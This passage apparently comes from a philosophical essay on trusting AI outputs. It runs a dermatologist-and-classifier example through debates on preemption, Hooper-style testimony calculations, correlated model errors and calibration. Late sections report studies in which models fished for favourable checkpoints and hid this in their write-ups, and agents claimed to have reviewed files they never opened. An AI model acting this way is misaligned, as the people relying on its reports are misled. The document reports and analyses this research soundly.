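The track-record argument still looks strong for choosing between the two labels. But it assumes that the dermatologist is equally likely to be right about every mole, and some moles are surely easier for her than others.

Suppose a doctor is 95% confident that a mole is malignant, and she is correct about 95% of the moles she feels this sure about. The classifier calls it benign. If the classifier is still right about 90% of such moles, either it is right and she is wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or she is right and it is wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Given that they disagree, the probability that the classifier is right is 0.045/0.14, or about 32%. She should therefore trust her own judgment in this case, even though the classifier has the better record overall.

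This could make a noticeable difference to the clinic. Imagine that she feels this sure about 400 of the 1,000 moles and is correct on 380 of them. To average 80% overall, she must be correct on 420 of the other 600. If she overrules the classifier only when she feels sure, she corrects 38 of its errors and replaces 18 of its correct labels with wrong ones. The number of correct labels rises from 900 to 920.

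But she may feel equally sure about those 400 moles while being right about only 320, no better than her usual 80%. The same policy would then correct 32 errors but make 72 correct labels wrong, and the total would fall to 860. The two situations could feel identical to her. So in deciding which label to believe, she does better by combining her reasons with the classifier's than by deferring to it only if she knows which cases she judges well.

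A preemptionist can accept all of this. By Zagzebski's own condition, the classifier is not an authority for the dermatologist on moles that she is more likely to judge correctly herself. Zagzebski makes a similar allowance for a church member who concludes, after reflection, that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about one teaching. She adds that a member who reached this conclusion very often would start to lose her reason for treating the Church as an authority at all. Likewise, a dermatologist who keeps overruling the classifier should ask whether it is better than she is or she is overconfident.

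With this allowance, the two views give much the same advice. The remaining dispute is about the order in which she thinks. She has to examine a mole and form an opinion before she can tell that it is one of the easy ones, so she cannot set her own reasons aside at the start. Lackey (2016), in *To preempt or not to preempt*, reaches a compatible conclusion, that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

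### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange thinks three familiar objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is an AI system. The first concerns uncritical deference. Even a good authority can miss something a less expert person knows. Because an AI system is opaque and usually right, its users may assume that what they know has already been taken into account. For example, a mole classifier that works from one photograph does not use last year's photograph, in which the mole was half the size.

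The second objection is that people can become entrenched, meaning that they trust a bad authority so completely that they lose the means to notice it is bad. Lange says that AI systems make this worse because they shape what people see and show no hesitation or self-doubt that would reveal a failure. The first reason applies better to a chatbot or a news feed than to a program that sorts pictures of skin moles.

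A chatbot's signs of doubt can mislead. Alnasser and colleagues put 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false", to each of 14 language models. The models apologised in a third of their 32,340 replies, but 59% of those apologies left the original claim unchanged. The share of replies that dropped the claim altogether ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The study was not designed to measure whether the models gave way when they were wrong. Still, the models differed so much that a doctor who tests a chatbot by pushing back may learn more about how its makers trained it than about her patient.

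Lange's third objection is that people who preempt lose their own grounds and get nothing in exchange. A human authority can often give reasons that the other person can come to understand. A doctor who abandons her reasoning for an unexplained label depends on the system without understanding anything new. A strict preemptionist would answer that she still has her old reasons and merely stops using them. That may be true at first, but after some years she could lose the skill that produced them, and Lange warns that such experts become a "passive conduit" for the AI's decisions. Trent Dougherty doubts that anyone can preempt at will, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs study. A dermatologist who has noticed an ugly mole may find it hard to give that impression no weight.

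As an alternative, Lange proposes that users defer to a proven system by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations. For the classifier, they might look like this:

- The case lies outside the domain in which testers validated the system, such as a mole under a fingernail when the tests included none.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors, such as the classifier's poor results on dark skin.
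- A comparably reliable authority disagrees. This could be another well-tested classifier or an outstanding specialist.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the mole's growth since last year.

This is sensible advice, but it departs less from preemption than Lange suggests. Lange calls it a total-evidence view, yet when none of the four situations arises, the user defers and her own opinion of the mole makes no difference. A preemptionist who allowed for defeaters could use nearly the same list.

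The list also seems to omit the case where the dermatologist is rightly 95% confident. The mole is of an ordinary, well-tested kind, she has seen only what the classifier saw, and no third party disagrees. Across all moles, her 80% is hardly comparable with the classifier's 90%. Lange could cover the case by asking how reliable she is on moles like this one, but then his third condition requires her to know her own strengths, which is the difficult part.

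Lange admits that few current AI systems would qualify for deference even by default. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

### When both the expert and the layperson defer

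Preemption is more plausible for the patient than for the dermatologist. He cannot read moles, so he loses little by dropping his own opinion. He may have useful evidence, such as his aunt's melanoma, but he can tell the dermatologist about it and then defer to her revised judgment. She usually can't do the same with the classifier. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing information and asking again, which would work with a chatbot but not with a program that accepts only pictures.

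If the patient and the dermatologist both preempt, the patient replaces his reasons with her word, and she has already replaced hers with the classifier's label. He is then deferring to the classifier, even if he doesn't know it. Her training and her examination of the mole add no evidence to the label, so when she says "benign", he has the same evidence as if he had read the screen himself.

When a dermatologist passes on a diagnosis from a classifier with a better record than hers, her patient may be no worse off for it. He also does better by believing her than by judging for himself, as Zagzebski's condition requires. But *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* separates whether someone is an expert from whether a given judgment of hers carries authority. The patient can be right that the dermatologist is an expert and still not realise that her expertise played no part in this diagnosis.

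Double preemption also leaves nobody to catch the classifier's mistakes. The patient drops his doubts because he thinks the dermatologist would have noticed a problem, and she drops hers because the classifier is usually right. Zagzebski, writing about religious traditions, says that nobody further along a simple chain of testimony is as justified as the person at the start. She accepts John Schwenkler's reply that real traditions add separate chains and double-checking. A clinic could add a similar check by having the dermatologist write down her own opinion before she sees the classifier's label. She could still adopt the label when the two differ, but the patient could learn whether his chance of a correct diagnosis was nearer 97% or 69%.

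### What would settle the dispute

Those written opinions would also provide the evidence that the philosophical arguments lack. When there are only two labels and the dermatologist overrules the classifier, exactly one of them is right. She is right in 80 of their 260 disagreements, so if she chose at random which ones to overrule, she would be right about 31% of the time. If her overrides do no better than that, her confidence is no guide to when she should trust herself. If they are right 40% of the time, she has some insight into her own strengths, but she would still report more correct diagnoses by always adopting the classifier's label. Overruling the classifier is better than deferring to it only if her overrides are right more than 50% of the time.

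In the example where her confidence was justified, she overruled the classifier 56 times and was right 38 times, or 68%. In the example where it was not, she overruled it 104 times and was right 32 times, which is the 31% expected by chance. A clinic could tell the two situations apart after about 1,000 moles if it learned the true diagnosis of every mole on which she overruled the classifier. That would require some biopsies she thought unnecessary. Medical trials can collect such results sooner, though from other doctors.

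## How errors add up, cancel or repeat along the chain

How often the patient hears the truth depends on how the dermatologist's mistakes combine with the classifier's. In 1699 the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* published an early attempt to calculate this kind of reliability, the anonymous essay *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*. Historians attribute it to the English clergyman George Hooper.

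### Hooper's calculation

Hooper measures certainty in money. Suppose a merchant hears that his ship has come in, which would make him £1,200 richer. If he would pay up to a sixth of that sum to insure himself against the report being false, he has five sixths of full certainty, and the news is worth £1,000 to him. If the messenger heard it from someone else, and both are equally credible, the merchant's certainty falls to five sixths of five sixths, or 25/36. Each further reporter who is equally credible multiplies it by five sixths again. Hooper also considers reporters with a credibility of 100/106 each, which he bases on an interest rate of 6%. At that rate, money payable in twelve years is worth about half as much today, and a report passed through twelve such people keeps about half its certainty.

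Certainty grows when several reporters vouch for the same thing separately. If two reporters each have a credibility of 5/6, the second removes 5/6 of the doubt left by the first, so together they give 35/36 of full certainty.

Hooper thought that written copies lose certainty far more slowly than spoken reports. If each copy keeps 100/101 of the certainty of the one before, it takes about 70 copies for certainty to fall to a half. A dermatologist who reads a label off a screen is more like a copyist than someone passing on a spoken report. If she reports 99% of the labels correctly and the classifier is right 90% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives 89.1%, so almost all the loss comes from the classifier.

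Multiplying the reporters' accuracies assumes that one mistake anywhere ruins the report. But on a yes-or-no question a second mistake can undo the first, as the Swiss scholars Prevost and Lhuilier pointed out in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797). If the classifier calls a malignant mole benign and the dermatologist misreads the label as "malignant", the patient hears the truth. With two reporters who are each right 5 times in 6, 25 reports in 36 are true because neither errs and one is true because both do, for a total of 26 in 36. After twelve reporters who are each right 100 times in 106, the report still has a 62% chance of being true. The correction is small for a short chain of good reporters. It nearly disappears when a question has many possible answers, because the second mistake would have to produce the right answer by chance.

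Following the mathematician Johann Lambert, Prevost and Lhuilier also corrected the figure for two reporters who agree. Out of 36 cases, both are right in 25, both are wrong in one, and they contradict each other in ten. If they agree, those ten cases are ruled out, so the chance that they are right is 25/26, or 96%. Hooper's 35/36 is the chance that at least one of them is right, before anyone knows whether they agree.

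Hooper's rules look better if the missing certainty stands for a lack of evidence instead of a chance of error. Shafer's *The combination of evidence* (1986) treats Hooper's method as the simplest example of combining evidence with belief functions, which allow this reading. But Hooper says that after twelve reporters it is an even bet whether the report is true, which treats the missing half of the certainty as the chance that the report is false.

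### When a longer chain gives weaker support

Roche and Shogenji prove a more general result in *Dwindling Confirmation*. They say that one statement supports another if it raises the other's probability. Take three statements: the dermatologist says "benign", the classifier's label was "benign", and the mole is benign. Suppose that anyone who already knew the label would learn nothing more about the mole from what she says. Her statement then supports the claim about the mole less than it supports the claim about the label. The proof requires each statement to support the next without either logically guaranteeing the other. It works for all thirteen of the main measures of support that they list, and each further link of the same kind weakens the support again.

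As they point out, the loss can be slight, and it would be if the dermatologist read the labels accurately. A mole can also be very likely to be benign even if her words add little support for that conclusion. If 99% of moles are benign, for example, the patient's very probably is too.

Roche and Shogenji use playing cards to show that support need not weaken along a chain when the first statement bears directly on the last. Learning that a card is either a face card or the ace of hearts raises the probability that it is a heart only from 25% to 31%. Being a heart is, in turn, only weak evidence that the card is a king, a queen or the ace of hearts. Yet the first statement raises the probability of this last one from 17% to 69%. Similarly, if the dermatologist has examined the mole, her opinion can contain information about it that the label does not.

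### The expert as a filter

Hooper's reporters pass on what they hear, but an expert can correct a claim or spoil it. Let e be the probability that the AI is wrong. The expert's catch rate, d, is the share of its wrong outputs that she corrects. Her false override rate, f, is the share of its right outputs that she wrongly rejects. On a yes-or-no question, the patient hears a wrong answer if the AI errs and she misses it, which has probability e(1 − d), or if the AI is right and she overrules it, which has probability (1 − e)f. Together these give:

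final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

She improves on the AI only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f, which means that she corrects more errors than she introduces. With a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, the results look like this:

| What the dermatologist does | Catch rate | False override rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every label | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Overrules a few labels, mostly wrong ones | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
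| Overrules more of the right labels | 30% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Ignores the classifier and judges by eye | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The last row again assumes that her errors are independent of the classifier's. Under that assumption, she has by far the best catch rate but also the worst final error. Judging whether experts are a useful check on AI therefore requires both rates, which medical trials have measured.

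If she catches 30% of the wrong labels, she breaks even when she rejects 3.3% of the right ones. If a better classifier were wrong only 2% of the time, then with the same catch rate she would have to reject fewer than about 0.6% of its right labels to reduce the total number of errors. So an expert whose skill stays the same can go from improving the AI's results to making them worse because the AI has improved.

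When a question has more than two possible answers, an expert who notices an error may replace it with another wrong answer, so only the errors she corrects should count towards her catch rate.

### When the condition is rare

Hooper also leaves out how likely the news was before anyone reported it. At the clinic, half of the moles are malignant. Suppose a pharmacy offers the same classifier to anyone with a mole, and only 1% of the moles are malignant. Out of 10,000 moles, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 malignant ones and 990 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged moles are malignant, or about 8%, compared with 90% at the clinic. Its benign labels are right 99.9% of the time.

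Pierre-Simon Laplace does the same kind of calculation in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that the ball is white. The probability that the report is true is 9/1,008, or less than 1%.

Some surprising reports deserve less suspicion. McGrew's *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025) describes a witness who is right 75% of the time and announces that ticket 1 has won a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Ticket 1 had only a 1% chance of winning, but the announcement still has a 75% chance of being true. This is because a mistaken witness could have named any of 99 losing tickets and would seldom have picked this one. The classifier, by contrast, has only one wrong label it can give a benign mole, so every mistake about a benign mole is a false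 alarm.

McGrew adds that agreement between independent witnesses can restore lost credibility. If a second, independent classifier with the same accuracy examined the 1,080 flagged moles, it would flag 81 of the malignant ones and 99 of the benign ones. Of the moles flagged by both classifiers, 45% would be malignant.

A dermatologist who is right 80% of the time could review the alarms instead. If her errors are also independent, she confirms 72 of the 90 correct alarms and 198 of the 990 false ones, so about 27% of the alarms she confirms are correct. Total errors fall from 1,000 to 226. By the filter formula she performs very well, with a catch rate of 79% and a false override rate of 0.2%. But missed cancers rise from 10 to 28, because she dismisses 18 correct alarms. For a rare and dangerous disease, it is safer to calculate the two rates separately for patients with and without it.

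### Second opinions that repeat the same error

All these gains from a second source depend on the two sources being independent. At the clinic, two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of moles and both wrong on 1%. When they agree, they are right about 98.8% of the time. If two doctors both repeat the classifier's label, they always agree, and they are right 90% of the time. If they both copy the label in half of the cases and otherwise judge independently with the same accuracy, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree.

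Copying also increases agreement. The independent sources agree on 82% of moles, the doctors who sometimes copy agree on 91%, and those who always copy agree on all of them. Patients who notice that their doctors always agree could easily mistake this for a sign of reliability.

Two sources can also make the same mistakes without copying. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often this happens. If the sources have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

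share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and the doctors who copy in half of the cases have a correlation of 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.25 would make the dermatologist a weaker check on the classifier. Her own judgment would be right about only 50 of every 100 moles that the classifier mislabels, instead of 80. When she and the classifier agree, they would be right 94% of the time instead of 97%.

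### Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

Two doctors might use AI systems from different companies, which helps if those systems fail on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

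When two sources make mistakes independently, their agreement on one of many possible answers is very strong evidence. Laplace imagines two witnesses, right 90% and 70% of the time, who name the same number drawn from an urn. If the urn holds only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it holds 100, the probability is 2,079/2,080, because independent mistakes would rarely fall on the same number. A patient who reasons this way when two chatbots name the same rare disease would be overconfident if both chatbots tend towards the same wrong answers.

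In Colombian law, the overlap was even greater. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, given their average accuracy of about 75%. At least one model was right on all but five questions, and at least one of those five depended on a document that the models had not seen. But a litigant who consulted all 15 models would not have known which one to believe.

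Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real medical cases, most of them with scans or X-rays. Doctors had chosen the cases for features likely to mislead a machine. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. If their errors had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about six such cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. These rates do not carry over to routine cases, because the doctors picked hard ones, but patients are most likely to want a second opinion when a case is hard.

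Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

Choosing a second model from a different family may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge whether claims were true, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity as well as from their answers. With one method of reading that activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With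 another method, the share was slightly higher for different families. This happens because the overlap in the formula depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. A second model whose errors are less correlated with the first's may therefore bring no benefit if it is also less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both label "61 is smaller than 72" as true and, when asked separately, also label "61 is larger than 72" as true, they share an error. A layperson could test a chatbot similarly by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. Contradictory answers would reveal an error, but consistent answers would be weak reassurance because a model can be consistently wrong.

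Forecasts matter more to a saver, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecast errors of three models from different companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and have no consistent bias, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by about 15% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% when the correlation is 0.2. A saver whose three advisers each rely on a different chatbot may therefore gain little from consulting all three.

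More accurate models may still be useful as second sources, because they make fewer errors to share. When two sources that are each right 95% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer is right about 97% of the time, even if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The figure is 94% for two sources that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors.

### Doctors, patients and chatbots

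A person and an AI system may check each other better than two AI systems do, since tiredness affects doctors but not programs. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which doctors' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. But some cases are hard for both. In breast screening, for example, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

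Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure this overlap before they adopt a language model. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model is wrong in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but the hospital finds 15. Showing that errors overlap no more than they would by chance takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would be precise enough to clear the model only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time.

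Errors that are independent in an audit can also become linked once the doctor and the model see each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, but in only 3% when it answered first. A doctor who tells a chatbot what she suspects before asking for its opinion may therefore get an answer that largely repeats her own.

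Patients can make a similar mistake with the doctor's opinion. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret their symptoms or get health advice, and surveyed 546. The interviewees often treated agreement between the AI and their doctor as independent confirmation. One had stomach pain and suspected a virus that people were talking about. The AI and the doctor both suggested recent meals as a more likely cause, and the patient came to trust the doctor more. In the survey, people who reported more agreement between the AI and their doctor also tended to trust doctors more, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that the agreement caused the trust.

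Such agreement is good evidence if the doctor reached her diagnosis without AI and without hearing what the chatbot had suggested. The survey did not measure whether doctors had used AI. Many interviewees also hid that they had used it and presented its suggestions as their own thoughts, partly because they feared seeming to distrust the doctor. One patient with a gum infection was told by a dentist to have a tooth extracted. The patient asked to try irrigation first, an idea that had come from an AI, and the dentist agreed. That agreement was some evidence that irrigation was a reasonable treatment, but weaker than if the dentist had proposed it unprompted.

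Patients can keep a doctor's opinion more separate from a chatbot's by describing their symptoms first and mentioning the chatbot's answer only after the doctor has given her own. They would still need to ask whether she had also consulted a chatbot.

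## How confidence changes as a claim is passed on

A diagnosis can pass unchanged from an AI system to a doctor to a patient while the confidence attached to it grows at each step. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims prove true. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains, people who report 70% confidence in each of many judgments are perfectly calibrated if about 70% of those judgments are correct.

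Calibration can go wrong in three places between the AI system and the layperson. The system may express more confidence than its record supports. The expert may leave out the uncertainty or add her own authority to the claim. The layperson may take fluent speech as a sign of certainty.

### A 70% chance that becomes 95%

Suppose the mole classifier prints a well-calibrated probability beside each label. It prints "benign, 70%" for one patient's mole. The dermatologist has no further evidence, but the mole reminds her of many harmless ones, and she becomes 85% confident. She tells the patient, "It is benign", and he becomes 95% confident.

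The Brier score measures how far stated confidence is from actual outcomes, so lower scores are better. For a prediction that a mole is benign, it counts a benign mole as 1 and a malignant one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the stated confidence, and averages the result over many cases. If 70 of 100 patients have a benign mole and 30 have cancer, but all of them are 95% confident that their mole is benign, the squared error is 0.0025 for each of the 70 and 0.9025 for each of the 30, which averages about 0.27.

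| | Confidence that the mole is benign | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 70% | 0.21 |
| Dermatologist | 85% | 0.23 |
| Patient | 95% | 0.27 |

Someone who knew nothing about moles and said 50% every time would score 0.25, better than the patient, even though nobody in the chain altered a fact. The exaggeration could also change what he does. If he would want a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer was above 10%, he should have one, but he goes home because he thinks the chance is 5%.

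If a claim has probability p of being true and someone believes it with confidence q, then:

average squared error = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, 0.21 here, reflects how uncertain the case is, and better reporting cannot reduce it. The second is the penalty for miscalibration. Because it squares the gap, exaggerations in the same direction produce a larger penalty together than the sum of their separate penalties. The dermatologist's extra 15 points would add 0.0225 on their own and the patient's extra 10 points would add 0.01, but together they add 0.0625. Opposite errors can cancel. If the patient knows that his dermatologist always sounds certain and discounts her words back to 70%, the second term is zero.

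### What the AI system reports

The classifier's 70% was accurate, but many AI systems give answers that their knowledge does not support. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether language models recognise gaps in their knowledge. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the test to measure how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly.

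AI models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time in November 2026, and its sister model Sol 55%. For October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

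Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about five per 100 questions, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right. A model with as many correct answers as Carbon but Astra's rate of guessing would give about 25 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only 70% of its answers would be right. Astra does better than that because it answers more questions correctly than Carbon. Argon answered only 48% correctly, but about 96% of the answers it gave were right. Carbon is the better choice for a doctor who wants as many correct answers as possible, but a doctor who cannot check the answers might prefer Argon.

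These rates measure how often a model answers when it should decline, not how firmly it words the answer. A guess does little harm if the model labels it as one. Asking the model how sure it is may not help much, though. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident, and less well calibrated, when an answer was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. A lawyer who wants a better estimate could therefore paste a chatbot's answer into a new conversation as her own and ask how likely it is to be right.

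Perfect calibration alone would not show the lawyer which answers are wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it attaches "75%" to every answer. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a separate ability, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls discrimination. In the paper's simulation, a right answer has a 71% chance of receiving more confidence than a wrong one, which is typical of the results it reviews. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the user would see about 380, of which 19 would be wrong.

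An AI system can create too much confidence in more ways with a long report than with a single answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method that matched a recent human one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are saved versions of the model, in this case ones that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Fable's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups' claims to novelty were not directly untrue, but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

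An AI agent that goes through a client's documents for a lawyer may skip some of them without telling her. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those incomplete runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in incomplete runs as in runs where they opened every file. The lawyer may honestly tell her client that the review found nothing, without knowing that it was incomplete.

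### What the expert adds and leaves out

An expert can have good reason to be more confident than the AI. If the dermatologist had judged the mole independently, with her usual 80% accuracy, her agreement with the AI would raise the chance that it is benign from 70% to about 90%. But her patient hears "It is benign" whether she judged the mole herself or only read the AI's label.

Leaving out the classifier's probability does harm even when patients know exactly how reliable the dermatologist is. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 moles benign, with a probability of 95% for 800 of them and 70% for the other 200. If those probabilities are accurate, 40 moles in the first group and 60 in the second are malignant, so "benign" is right 90% of the time. Patients who know this record and are 90% confident in every "benign" are perfectly calibrated, but they can't tell which group they are in.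 If the dermatologist told the 200 patients in the second group that their probability was only 70%, and they all had biopsies, she would find 60 of the 100 missed cancers.

Experiments suggest that using AI can make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. Among 300 participants randomly assigned to receive AI advice or none, those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had deleted a key step from each AI-written plan. People who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

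Confidence can be excessive even when it rises along with accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people who used AI scored about 3 points higher but overestimated their performance by about 4 points. The pattern in medicine may be less uniform. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Charlotte Cheatle and Adrian Banks on diagnosis tasks, in which using AI could leave people either overconfident and inaccurate or accurate and underconfident.

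It is unclear how far this applies to professional advice. A dermatologist might check more carefully than someone planning a camping trip, because she has a licence to lose and patients to answer to. But she might also be more used to giving firm verdicts. These experiments recorded how confident people felt, but not what they would have told someone who depended on them.

### What the listener hears

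Listeners usually have only a speaker's words to judge how sure to be of a claim. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works when the speaker is a language model. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants did not see the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, which the researchers could use to measure its confidence.

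When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence matched the models' accuracy much less well than the models' own probabilities did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' ratings were higher for it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities contained information about likely mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

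Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. They compared bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", with explanations whose median length was 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The models in this study are now old, but the problem remains that readers who cannot judge the content of an explanation can still notice its length and tone.

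Many newer models also display a chain of thought, the text that a model generates on its way to an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects people who cannot check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Their results imply these rates of acceptance:

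| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 76% | 54% |
| Answer and a case for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% |

People who saw the chain of thought accepted more answers, but almost all of the increase was in right answers. This only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The clearest sign that people were wrongly persuaded is the small rise in wrong answers accepted when they saw only a case in favour. Each group had 25 people and made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Explaining the case both for and against an answer looks promising, for the same reason that a patient benefits from hearing why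 his mole might not be benign, but it needs a larger test.

Lack and colleagues suggest that visible reasoning might be persuasive because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so readers start to treat the system as a thinker. To defer to it, readers must also believe that it is epistemically superior, meaning better placed to know than they are. Lack and colleagues trace this belief to computers' old reputation for precision and objectivity, combined with the newer impression that chatbots understand what they write. Readers may then take the displayed steps as an expert's reasons, even though the model may not have reached its answer that way.

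Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it experimentally. They cite a medical study in which some participants saw AI explanations that contradicted known facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They also cite dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased laypeople's automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. On this evidence, a dermatologist should be careful about repeating a chatbot's reasons to a patient, who is more easily swayed and will probably think the reasons are the dermatologist's own.

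Lack and colleagues go further, saying that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. That seems too strong if the chain of thought helped Palod's participants recognise right answers. It might be better to treat displayed reasoning as something to check, which helps experts more than laypeople.

### Passing the uncertainty on

People can understand uncertainty when a speaker states it. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose with the certainty expressed. When the researchers then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's own confidence, participants' confidence was much better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

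However, their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. A layperson can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. But a patient who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful can ask for a biopsy, while someone taking a multiple-choice test has no way to get more evidence. Doctors can compare a doubtful output with what they already know, and in at least one medical experiment, seeing the AI's confidence helped them.

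Such candour may make the speaker seem less competent. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that users prefer answers that sound certain, so training models on users' preferences can make the models sound surer. Lack and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a witness's apparent confidence even when the testimony contained contradictions. A dermatologist who admits to a 30% chance of cancer could lose patients to a colleague who says "benign" about the same mole. Her patients would have to follow many diagnoses to discover that she was better calibrated, and most will see only their own.

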